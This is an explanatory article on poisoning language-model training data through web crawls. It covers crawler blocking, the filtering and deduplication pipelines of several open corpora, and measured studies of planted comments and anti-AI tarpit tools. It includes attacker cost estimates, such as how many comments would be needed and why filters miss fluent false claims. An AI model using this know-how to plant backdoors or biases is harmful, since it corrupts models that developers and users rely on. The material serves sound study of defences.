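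The available figures on crawler blocking are second-hand. *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit* (Fernandez, 2026), a marketing agency's article, states that Cloudflare, a large network provider, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since 1 July 2025. A robots.txt file that Cloudflare manages for its customers covers another 3.8 million domains. Fernandez also reports that about 492,000 sites name Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt, roughly 95% of them to block it. *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, a search-marketing newsletter by metehanai, claims that the 1,000 most popular websites block CCBot more often than any other crawler.

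Blocking probably raises the share of crawled sites whose owners want their text collected. A news publisher may block CCBot to protect its articles, but someone trying to poison a model has good reason to let it in. Default blocking has a similar effect if owners can switch it off, because an attacker will do so, unlike an owner who has never heard of CCBot.

The size of the shift is much less certain. If sites that block the crawler would have filled a share *b* of a crawl, and the crawler used that space for other sites instead, it would take 1/(1 − *b*) times as many pages from those other sites. That is about 5% more pages if *b* is 5%, and about 43% more if *b* is 30%. About 467,000 sites block CCBot by name, equal to 1.4% of the number of domains in the August crawl. Their share of the pages could be higher, because popular sites have larger page allowances.

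The size of recent crawls doesn't show whether blocking has shrunk them either. Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.61 billion pages, and the figure a year later was 2.16 billion. Blocking may have contributed to the fall, but Common Crawl attributes changes in crawl size to the supply of starting addresses, the schedule for revisiting pages and operating problems.

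AI companies also run their own crawlers. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, collects pages only for OpenAI, whereas the pages CCBot collects are available to everyone who trains on Common Crawl. A page that gets into Common Crawl could therefore reach several developers' models. Common Crawl's ranking rules do not show how GPTBot chooses pages, so an attacker who targets a particular company's model can't use them to estimate the chance of success.

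### Which parts of the cost are flat

The formula given earlier, *c* × *n*/*p*, treats every attempt as equally expensive. Separating out the one-off costs gives

total cost = *F* + (*w* + *a*) × *n*/*p*,

where *F* is the cost of getting started, *w* the cost of writing one document and *a* the cost of placing it, with *n* and *p* as before. The inclusion probability *p* matters a great deal. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the corpus must make 2,500 attempts if *p* is 10%, and 250,000 if it is 0.1%.

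| Part of the cost | What it grows with | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack | Nothing, as it is paid once | The behaviour the attacker wants to plant |
| Writing documents | Number of attempts, if each needs new text | Very little, because text is cheap to generate |
| Registering and running sites | Number of sites | The crawler's ranking rules and page allowances |
| Posting on other people's sites | Number of posts | Moderation, bans and limits on posting |
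| Waiting for a crawl | Number of crawls missed | The crawler's schedule and revisiting rules |

Only the first row is unaffected by the number of attempts the attacker makes. Writing and placing text both cost more with more attempts, and placing it can also get harder, because a moderator who might miss one malicious post is likely to notice thousands. The last three rows depend on the crawler and the websites involved, so they don't change if a developer trains on twice as much text from the same crawls.

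However, the way a developer enlarges a corpus can affect an attacker's chances. Common Crawl's monthly crawls have not grown over the past year, so a developer who wants more text from it has to combine more crawls or discard less of their content. Combining crawls gives a planted page more chances to be captured. If the page stays online and each crawl independently has a chance *q* of capturing it, the chance that at least one of *T* crawls captures it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*. With a *q* of 5%, that is 5% for one crawl and 46% for twelve. This probably overestimates the chance for a low-ranked site, because the crawler may skip it every time for the same reason.

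Only crawls made after the attacker publishes the page count towards *T*. The 104 snapshots behind Olmo 3 include many old ones, and a page published today can't enter any of them. A new attacker therefore gets more chances when a developer adds each new crawl as it appears, but not when the developer adds older crawls.

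## What do filtering, deduplication and rewriting remove?

Filtering, deduplication and the final selection discard most of what a crawler collects, but none of these stages checks whether a page is true or why someone published it. The pass rates that developers publish (the share of documents that survive a stage) describe ordinary web pages, and a planted page may be more or less likely to pass.

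### Text extraction and language

Common Crawl offers each page both as HTML and as plain text. The plain text includes a lot of menus and other boilerplate, so many developers extract the text from the HTML themselves. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) and *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the DCLM corpus, both report that small models performed better when trained on text extracted this way than on Common Crawl's plain text.

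Extraction programs differ in what they treat as the main text of a page. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, ran several extractors over the same 10,000 crawl files. Resiliparse, which DCLM and Dolma 3 use, produced 279.4 billion tokens, while Trafilatura, which FineWeb uses, produced 136.7 billion. A passage outside the main article may therefore enter one corpus and not another, regardless of its content.

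A small classifier then estimates each page's language. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. In the FLUX test, only 54.6 billion of the tokens that Resiliparse produced were English, so this stage alone can remove four fifths of the text, but it does not stop an attacker who writes in English.

### Rule-based filters

The next filters are rules based on counting. Many developers use versions of the Gopher rules, named after a language model from Google's DeepMind. As *AboutMe* (2024) describes them, these rules limit a page's length (50 to 100,000 words), average word length, ratio of symbols to words and repetition. Related rules count bullet points, ellipses and common words such as "the". The repetition rules affected 13.4% of the web pages examined in *AboutMe*, while the symbol rule affected only 0.1%.

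Penedo and colleagues added their own filtering rules, chosen to raise benchmark scores. They computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same old crawl, and looked for values that were more common in the worse one, which gave them 16 candidate rules. They then trained small models on text filtered by each rule and kept the three that raised scores most. Together these removed about 22% of tokens. The team rejected another rule, from an older corpus called C4, because it removed about 30% by itself.

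The thresholds matter as much as the choice of rules. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan. A conventional set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion of the team's 39.1 billion documents. The team considered this wasteful, partly because the rules discarded technical pages full of formulas. They dropped five rules and relaxed three, which raised the number kept to 34.2 billion.

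Some filters delete bad lines instead of whole documents. In an experiment by Gowtham and colleagues, a conventional set of document-level rules reduced a sample from 42.4 billion tokens to 23.4 billion, while a pipeline that cut individual lines where possible kept 27.2 billion. If an attacker adds a passage to someone else's page, a line-level rule can delete the passage and keep the page. Under a document-level rule, whether the passage survives depends mainly on the rest of the page.

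Developers also discard pages from websites on published blocklists. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German language model, describes a list that covers malware, phishing and fake news as well as adult content. Blocklists are the closest a standard pipeline comes to checking who published a page, but they only contain sites that somebody has already identified.

### Quality classifiers

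A quality classifier scores how closely a document resembles examples of good text. Li, Fang and colleagues trained one for DCLM on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions and answers and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum where users explain things simply. The other half were random pages from a filtered web corpus. The classifier uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words on a page. Li, Fang and colleagues kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores.

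They chose the positive examples by comparing the benchmark scores of the resulting models. At one model size, the average score was 35.7 with Wikipedia articles as the positive examples and 41.0 with the instructions and forum posts. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training text, and "quality" here means whatever improves a model's scores.

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu by selecting educational pages from FineWeb. They had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. Keeping only pages rated 3 or higher left 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Even with the smaller model, rating the whole corpus took 6,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

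Speed is one reason to use such simple classifiers. Gowtham and colleagues classified 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes with a word-based classifier, but needed 21.5 hours with a neural network of 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

CuraWeb's developers trained a model to rate several qualities of each document separately, and discarded any document that scored low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. This removed 11 billion of 34.2 billion documents. The safety score might catch some openly harmful text, but Li, Zhou and colleagues report that most rejected pages failed because of their form, such as garbled text or broken sentences, rather than factual errors or the opinions they expressed.

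### Exact and near-duplicate removal

To remove exact duplicates, software computes a hash of each document and keeps one document per hash. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion this way.

Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the total number of different items in them. For example, "the cat sat on the mat today" and "the cat sat on the mat yesterday" each contain six pairs of adjacent words. They share five pairs and contain seven different pairs in total, so their Jaccard similarity is 5/7, or about 0.71.

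A corpus with billions of documents is too large to compare every document with every other one. A method called MinHash avoids this by reducing each document to a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns each word pair an arbitrary but consistent number, and the software records the lowest number in each document. It repeats this with other hash functions to build the list.

| Word pair | Sentences containing it | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
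|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | Both | 41 | 18 | 63 |
| cat sat | Both | 12 | 57 | 30 |
| sat on | Both | 77 | 25 | 49 |
| on the | Both | 35 | 90 | 22 |
| the mat | Both | 58 | 33 | 71 |
| mat today | "Today" only | 66 | 9 | 84 |
| mat yesterday | "Yesterday" only | 23 | 46 | 38 |

The lowest numbers are 12, 9 and 22 for the "today" sentence and 12, 18 and 22 for the "yesterday" sentence, so two of the three match. A match occurs when the lowest number across both sentences belongs to a pair that both contain. The probability of a match equals the sentences' Jaccard similarity, so with many hash functions the share of matches approaches 0.71.

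Penedo and colleagues used sequences of five words and 112 hash functions, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For documents with similarity *s*, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

which is over 99.9% at a similarity of 0.9, 77% at 0.75 and 5% at 0.5. The software then gathers linked documents into clusters and keeps one from each. FineWeb's developers kept a random one, and Dolma 3's kept the most recently crawled.

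MinHash is a common method. According to *LSHBloom* (2024), the developers of GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3 all used it. DCLM's developers instead kept a compact record of word sequences already seen, because this was easier to run on very large datasets. They found almost no difference between the models that resulted from the two methods.

### What deduplication does to a set of poisoned documents

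If an attacker publishes the same document on 250 websites, deduplication across the whole corpus leaves only one copy, but it leaves all 250 documents if each is worded differently. Software can generate differently worded documents almost as cheaply as copies.

Many copies of a page can survive deduplication. FineWeb's developers first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved their test models. In one old crawl, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and up to 96 copies of a page that stayed online throughout.

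Some developers put repetition back deliberately. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a report on a corpus of European Portuguese, describes software that keeps one document from each cluster and gives it a weight, so that developers can repeat documents that had more copies. The software caps the weight for very large clusters, which are usually spam. Ettinger and colleagues also regard many copies as a weak sign of quality, but they removed the copies and later repeated documents based on classifier scores.

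Deduplication can also remove repeated passages, not just copies of whole documents. Ettinger and colleagues searched for long passages that recurred in different documents and deleted the repeats, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This removed 14% of the remaining text but only about 1% of the documents. It could reduce the number of copies of a long passage that an attacker had pasted into many pages.

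Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning. A neural network converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. Li, Zhou and colleagues applied this method to CuraWeb after MinHash deduplication and removed another 19.4% of documents, many of them pages built from one template with different details. The method might also remove poisoned documents that share a message but differ in wording.

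But semantic deduplication makes many mistakes. In a sample of the document pairs with the highest similarity scores, an AI model labelled 37.5% as not real duplicates. Li, Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 28% by removing a document only if it closely resembled several others. Li, Fang and colleagues tried an earlier semantic method for DCLM but left it out because it slightly lowered benchmark scores.

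### Topic selection

After cleaning a corpus, developers decide how much of each subject to include. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's web documents into 24 topics, and each topic into 20 levels of quality. They trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a set of test tasks. The chosen mixture contains much more science and software than the web does.

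A web document that passed every earlier stage had, on average, a one-in-three chance of surviving this selection. The odds could be quite different for an attacker trying to influence answers on one subject.

### How much the pipelines keep

The table gives the published figures in the order each team ran the stages. The percentages are calculated from the amounts before and after each stage.

| Corpus | Stage | What remained | Pass rate |
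|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Extraction, blocklist, language and Gopher rules | 36 trillion tokens | No starting figure |
| FineWeb | Near-duplicate removal within each crawl | 20 trillion tokens | 56% |
| FineWeb | Further rules | 15 trillion tokens | 75% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational classifier | 1.3 trillion tokens | 9% |
| DCLM | All stages, starting from 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion tokens | 1.6% |
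| Dolma 3 | Blocklist, rules and language, starting from 252.6 billion documents | 38.8 billion documents | 15% |
| Dolma 3 | Exact duplicate removal | 12.8 billion documents | 33% |
| Dolma 3 | Near-duplicate removal | 9.8 billion documents | 77% |
| Dolma 3 | Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion documents | 99% |
| Dolma 3 | Topic and quality selection | 3.15 billion documents | 33% |
| CuraWeb | Exact duplicate removal, starting from 184.9 billion documents | 41.4 billion documents | 22% |
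| CuraWeb | Blocklist | 39.1 billion documents | 94% |
| CuraWeb | Relaxed rules | 34.2 billion documents | 87% |
| CuraWeb | Quality classifier | 23.2 billion documents | 68% |
| CuraWeb | Near-duplicate removal | 8.0 billion documents | 34% |
| CuraWeb | Semantic deduplication | 6.4 billion documents | 81% |

DCLM's developers kept the top 10% of documents at the last stage. If those documents were of average length, the earlier stages must have left about 38 trillion tokens, or 16% of the original pool.

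Overall, Dolma 3 kept 1.2% of documents and DCLM kept 1.6% of tokens. CuraWeb had 3.5% of its documents left before a final selection, which produced a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. The German corpus in *From Data to Device* kept 19% of its words, but its developers selected German pages while downloading, so the starting word count already excluded most of the web.

These totals are hard to compare because the pipelines started from different data. When Gowtham and colleagues ran their own pipeline and DCLM's on the same crawl, the totals were much closer, at 50 billion and 40 billion tokens.

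The totals are also a poor guide to whether a new page would be kept, because many of the discarded documents were duplicates. Of CuraWeb's 41.4 billion distinct documents, 56% passed the blocklist, the rules and the quality classifier. A stricter pipeline would pass fewer, as the test of conventional rules on the same corpus showed.

### Why these filters do not find attackers

Developers mostly choose filters by training small models on different versions of a corpus and comparing benchmark scores. This method can't identify filters that are good at removing poison, because removing 250 documents from several billion would not visibly change a benchmark score. Souly and colleagues found that even a successful backdoor left such scores almost unchanged.

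The filters may still remove some poison by accident, but finding poison requires detectors built for that purpose. Gibberish and text full of odd symbols resemble the junk that the rules and classifiers target, whereas a fluent page with a false claim can have the same word lengths, vocabulary and layout as a truthful one. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested public pipelines on text that people had deliberately filled with errors, and concluded that the pipelines select documents by format without checking whether the content is correct.

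### Rewriting by a language model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) describes a method called WRAP, in which an existing model paraphrases pages in a chosen style, such as Wikipedia's or a question-and-answer format. The new model trains on both the paraphrases and the original pages. WRAP made pretraining about three times faster on C4, a noisy web corpus.

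Paraphrasing is meant to change a page's wording but keep its meaning, so it is more likely to remove a backdoor that depends on an unusual string or a block of gibberish than a false claim in ordinary prose. Graf and colleagues confirmed this pattern in tests with planted text. WRAP gives less protection than this suggests because it keeps the original pages in the training data. If a developer paraphrases one page in several styles after deduplication, a false claim that survives can appear in several differently worded documents.

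Rewriting may also bring back pages that filters would have removed. *RePro* (2025) describes small models that rewrite web text with up to 87 times less computing time than an earlier method. A model trained on the rewritten version of 72 billion tokens performed better than one trained for longer on only the best original pages, with the same total computing. Developers therefore have a reason to rewrite weak pages instead of discarding them, and any false claims on those pages could reach the model in better prose.

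The share of synthetic text differs greatly between stages of training. FineWeb, DCLM and CuraWeb are selections of web text with no rewriting stage. Dolma 3's main mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens contains no source that its developers label as synthetic. Olmo 3 trained on that mixture and then on a second one of 100 billion tokens, about 58% of which was synthetic. Across both mixtures, the synthetic share is about 1%.

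Models produced nearly half of the synthetic text in the second mixture, about 26 billion tokens, by rewriting mathematics pages, program code, forum posts and Wikipedia passages. Ettinger and colleagues found that rewriting did not always help. Of the five kinds of synthetic text they tested from Nemotron-CC, another web corpus, they used only the question-and-answer pairs, because the other four gave worse results than natural text.

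One per cent may not be typical of recent models. The Trinity models' training data also included synthetic text, and many developers of other models publish too little about their training data for outsiders to calculate a share.

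## How much planted text reaches a training corpus in measured tests?

Very little planted text gets through in the two studies that have tracked it, but a small amount is enough for an attacker who wants a few hundred documents in the corpus. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on other people's web pages and estimated that about 0.13% of random attempts would reach a corpus built like Dolma 3. Zhang and colleagues searched 443 million FineWeb documents for the output of tools that some website owners already use against AI crawlers, and found one page.

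### Comments under other people's pages

Graf and colleagues call their method HALFLIFE. It splits the inclusion probability *p* into three shares:

*p* = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is in the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters).

Each share is a fraction of the pages that passed the previous step, so multiplying the three shares gives the chance that a randomly chosen page passes all three steps.

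To estimate the share of pages with comments, the researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and searched the pages' code for signs of known comment systems. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

To test whether planted text survives extraction, the researchers replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages with their own text and ran the extraction program that Dolma 3 uses. The new text survived in 71.9% of cases. They also posted comments on a private test site, rather than on real websites, to avoid harming anyone, and confirmed that the text appeared in both the saved page and the extracted version.

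For the third, they ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% passed. The table shows what happens to a million random pages over the whole test.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
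| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

Deduplication removed nothing further. The result is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

An attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus needs about 190,000 attempts, by the formula *n*/*p* given earlier (250/0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

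That number of attempts would produce 250 documents on average, so the attacker would fall short about half the time. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, making about 11% more attempts would raise the chance of reaching 250 to 95%. But pages on the same website tend to pass or fail together, so the attacker would need a larger margin.

The 190,000 attempts count pages picked at random, most of which have no comment section. An attacker can see this before posting, so the number of comments posted would be 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300. This is also the relevant number for moderation.

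Graf and colleagues also compare their result, 0.13% of the crawl, with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% is an upper limit, because an attacker could reach it only by commenting on all of the roughly 73 million suitable pages in the crawl.

### The host page decides

Whether a page passes the filters depends mostly on the page rather than the comment. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages passed with their original comments and 5.5% passed after the comments were replaced. They do not regard the difference as significant, though it means about a quarter fewer pages passed.

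The researchers also tested whether an attacker could improve a comment's odds of survival through trial and error. GPT-4.1 wrote comments that made false factual claims, defamed public figures or misstated which company had built an AI model. The researchers ran each comment through the simulated pipeline, told GPT-4.1 whether it had survived, and asked for a better version. The survival rate did not rise significantly over successive rounds.

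Both results make sense if a few dozen words seldom change a whole page's score. The attacker gains little from polishing the text, and filters that score whole documents offer little protection.

### Advertisements

Graf and colleagues studied online advertisements that networks place on websites automatically, without the owner approving each one, and concluded that they do not work as a way to plant text in a training corpus.

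Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, which fetch the advertisements. Of more than a million advertising slots across 330,567 crawled pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

Some other crawlers do run the scripts, so Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that text extraction does not read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it came from the advertising platform or its leftover code, not from advertisers.

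The test left out sponsored articles and other advertisements that the publisher approves. These may well reach a corpus, but an attacker would have to arrange them with each publisher separately.

### Rewriting

Graf and colleagues also tested how much planted text remains after a language model paraphrases the page. They took four kinds of poison from earlier research, inserted each into about 300 pages that had passed the filters, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph.

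| Planted text | Pages tested | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

The third row shows how rewriting can break a backdoor. The rewrite removes the trigger but usually keeps the harmful answer, so the model can't learn to link the two.

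The first row is most relevant to the figure of 250 documents, because Souly and colleagues got that figure using gibberish. If a developer rewrote every page and kept no originals, an attacker would need about 15 million random attempts to get 250 gibberish documents into the corpus. For claims, rewriting would raise the number only from 190,000 to about 285,000. Both estimates depend on the filters treating all four kinds of text alike, but Graf and colleagues reported filter results only for the claims. The estimates also apply only to rewritten text, which makes up a small part of the open corpora described earlier.

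### What the estimate leaves out

Many comment sections require users to register. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429 (23%) accept comments without an account. If the same share applies to the 3.4%, *p* falls to 0.03% for an attacker without accounts, and the number of random pages rises to about 820,000.

The correction may not be needed, because the two counts are inconsistent. The appendix lists more than twice as many pages with comment systems as the main text has pages of any kind, even though it covers half as many archive files. According to Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), that crawl has 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files, so 100 complete files would hold about 2.16 million pages. On that basis, 17% of pages would have a comment system and 3.9% would accept comments without an account. The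 second figure is close to the main text's 3.4%, so the main text may already count only pages that accept comments without an account, though it describes them as pages with comments.

The test used only pages from a finished crawl, so the crawler had already selected them. A real attacker who posts a comment has to wait for the crawler to revisit the page.

Common Crawl's figures imply that its December 2025 crawl recaptured at most 53% of the pages in its October 2025 crawl. The December crawl contained 2.16 billion pages, of which 783 million were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The other 1.38 billion were return visits. The 53% assumes that every return visit was to one of the October crawl's 2.61 billion pages. The true share must be lower, because some return visits were to pages from older crawls.

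With a return rate of 50%, *p* drops to about 0.07% and the attacker needs about 370,000 random pages. A comment that stays online for several crawls has more chances to be collected. Popular pages also have better odds than obscure ones because Common Crawl tries to take fresh and frequent snapshots of them.

The simulation replaced published comments with the planted text, so every planted comment was treated as having already passed the website's spam filters and moderators. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that protections on the website's own servers could make their estimate too high.

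They give no figure for this. If websites deleted nine out of ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. With a return rate of 50% as well, the number would be about 126,000. A campaign that large would also be more likely to attract attention, which could raise the share of deleted comments further.

The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about 34 times as many. If poisoning depends on the amount of text rather than the number of documents, 250 of their documents are equivalent to 8,400 comments in the final corpus. Getting that many through would take about 6.2 million random pages, or 210,000 posted comments.

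Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments could produce the same backdoor. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their typical length. The estimate of 190,000 attempts therefore combines a survival rate for short, fluent claims with a threshold for long documents full of gibberish.

### How many comments would it take to change a model?

Graf and colleagues' training experiments are a better match for the comment test because they used the same kind of text. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and set the poison as a share of those tokens. A reader can use these two numbers to calculate how much poisoned text each model saw, then compare models that saw similar amounts in corpora of very different sizes.

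| Model | Training tokens | Poison rate (tokens) | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
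| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.01% | 2.84 million | 17.6 points |

In the first and last pairs, the two models shifted almost equally, even though the larger model's corpus was about 11 times as big. In the middle pair, the larger model shifted less. This is weak evidence that the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share of the corpus for opinions, as it does for simple backdoors, because model size changed along with corpus size and the larger corpora were hundreds of times smaller than those of current models.

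At 50 tokens per comment, the first row corresponds to 5,200 comments in the corpus. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, reaching that number would take nearly four million random pages, or about 130,000 posted comments, before allowing for moderation or missed visits.

Even then, little of the effect may remain in a finished assistant. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean data, the shift fell from 9.5 points to 5.5 in the first row and from 11.1 to 1.5 in the second.

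The experiment may also overstate the attacker's success, because the training data for each pair of companies repeated the same 40 question-and-answer pairs many times, with no moderator or filter to remove the copies.

### Tools that already feed text to crawlers

Some website owners who object to AI training do more than block crawlers. Zhang and colleagues, a team based at the CISPA research centre in Germany, studied three tools for this purpose:

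- Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can set up their sites so that an AI crawler's request gets a reply from Poison Fountain instead of the real page.
- Nepenthes is a crawler tarpit, a program that traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. It strings words together according to how often they follow one another in real text.
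- Iocaine is another tarpit, whose pages contain titles, strings of words and links but no article.

People who use these tools disagree about whether they work. Zhang and colleagues read 43 Reddit discussions containing testable claims about the tools' output. In 11, participants said the output gets past the filters on training data, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

To find out what crawlers had collected, the researchers identified eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as sources of such text. They then searched the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 and checked the content of each saved page. Three of the eight had output in the archive. Together they accounted for 704 captures and 564 distinct documents:

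- 495 documents came from a Nepenthes maze.
- 55 came from a tarpit that a blogger had built.
- 14 came from Poison Fountain.

The other five sites contributed nothing, for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another returned only "too many requests" errors.

Poison Fountain's 14 documents are the most informative of these results. The service produces a new text for every request, yet the crawler took about two documents a month from the service's own address. This fits well with Anthropic's view that access is the attacker's main difficulty. More text would not have helped, because the crawler controls how many pages it takes from a site.

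The count of 564 is a minimum. Zhang and colleagues also found 4,353 distinct documents from two sites owned by Iocaine's developer, but they left these out of the total because no Reddit post in their data had named the sites. The count would also exclude website owners who use Poison Fountain without announcing it. Searching for known passages would not reveal them, since each error the researchers confirmed occurred only once in 2,000 samples.

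### What the filters did with this text

Zhang and colleagues then ran samples of the tools' output through their reconstructions of three text pipelines. For comparison, they also ran unfiltered web pages, real technical documentation and documents from FineWeb through them.

| Text | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
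| Nepenthes, built from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered pages that pass the language filter | 33.2% | 46.8% | Not reported |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| FineWeb documents | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Among pages that pass the language filter, ordinary web text passes FineWeb's remaining filters much more often than Poison Fountain text does, and C4's slightly less often. When all pages are counted, Poison Fountain text passes more often under both, but that comparison is unfair because most of the ordinary pages are not in English.

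The filters removed Poison Fountain text for reasons other than its errors. A single rule about the form of the text caused 97.2% of the removals, and that rule removed an even larger share of real technical documentation, which much of Poison Fountain's output resembles. The quality classifiers did not help. DCLM's classifier, applied on its own, scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

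Planted code passed filtering more easily. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters of StarCoder2, a model trained on public code, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of Poison Fountain's code that contained errors, which three annotators found to be 66.5% in a sample taken before filtering and 65.2% in what the filters kept.

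The 93.6% is the pass rate for the last stage only, not the probability that faulty code enters the corpus. StarCoder2's developers took code from public repositories, not from web crawls, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository, and the developers would then have to select that repository.

The researchers also tested poisoned data from three published attacks, on movie reviews, code completion and chatbot training, to check that the result was not specific to these tools. The poisoned examples passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the rates for the clean examples they were based on.

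Page layout made far more difference. The blogger's tarpit had a 69.1% survival rate in the FineWeb pipeline, so Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its page format and varied one feature at a time. The survival rate ranged from 0% to 91.9%, although the text was equally meaningless in every version.

This seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' finding that repeated revision did not help, but the two attackers control different amounts of a page. A commenter can change only a few dozen words, while a website's owner can change all of it but has a harder time getting the crawler to visit.

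### One page in FineWeb

Not every page in Common Crawl reaches a training corpus, so Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb, which at the time included crawls up to June 2025. Of the three sources they had found in the archive, only the Nepenthes maze had pages from that period. They scanned the FineWeb documents from two of the crawls, more than 443 million in all, and found one page from the maze. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

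The two crawls had captured 36 pages from the maze, and one of them (2.8%) ended up in FineWeb. That is very close to the 3.0% of archived maze pages that passed the researchers' reconstruction of the FineWeb pipeline. This is the only case in either study where a predicted rate can be compared with a real corpus. However, the observed rate is based on a single page that got through, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14%.

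In the comment test, 4.0% of comments on crawled pages survived both extraction and filtering. The two studies used different text and pipelines, so the similarity of their results may be a coincidence. But both suggest that once a crawler has saved a page, text of this kind has a chance of a few per cent of reaching the corpus.

Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the tools' output, so its effect is unknown, though it is probably negligible at these volumes. Poison Fountain's errors are all different, so they do not repeat the same trigger or false claim as the backdoor experiments did. The output is closer to an attempt to lower a model's general quality. The success of such an attempt depends on the poison rate, and a few hundred faulty documents among billions would be far too few.

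### Does the inclusion probability rise as corpora grow?

Souly and colleagues argue that larger corpora help the attacker because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays flat and because "the attack surface for injecting malicious content expands proportionally" as datasets grow. They did not test the second claim, which is true of some kinds of growth but not others.

Having more places to post does not by itself make each of an attacker's attempts more likely to succeed. At Graf and colleagues' rate, the December 2025 crawl had about 73 million pages with comments, and the attacker in their example needs to post on 6,300. Doubling the number of pages would make little difference, except that the attacker could spread the comments more thinly and so avoid some moderation. A small language has fewer places to post, but Graf and colleagues expect that an attacker could more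 easily supply a large share of the text available in it.

What affects the cost is the inclusion probability, and this depends on how the developer makes the corpus larger.

| How the corpus grows | Chance that one newly planted page is included |
|---|---|
| Using a larger random share of the same filtered text | Rises in proportion, until the developer uses all of it |
| Filtering less strictly | Rises, for pages that the old filters would have removed |
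| Adding crawls made after the page went online | Rises, by less with each further crawl |
| Adding crawls made before the page went online | Stays the same |
| Repeating documents during training | Stays the same, but the model sees an included page more often |
| Adding text from sources other than the web | Stays the same |

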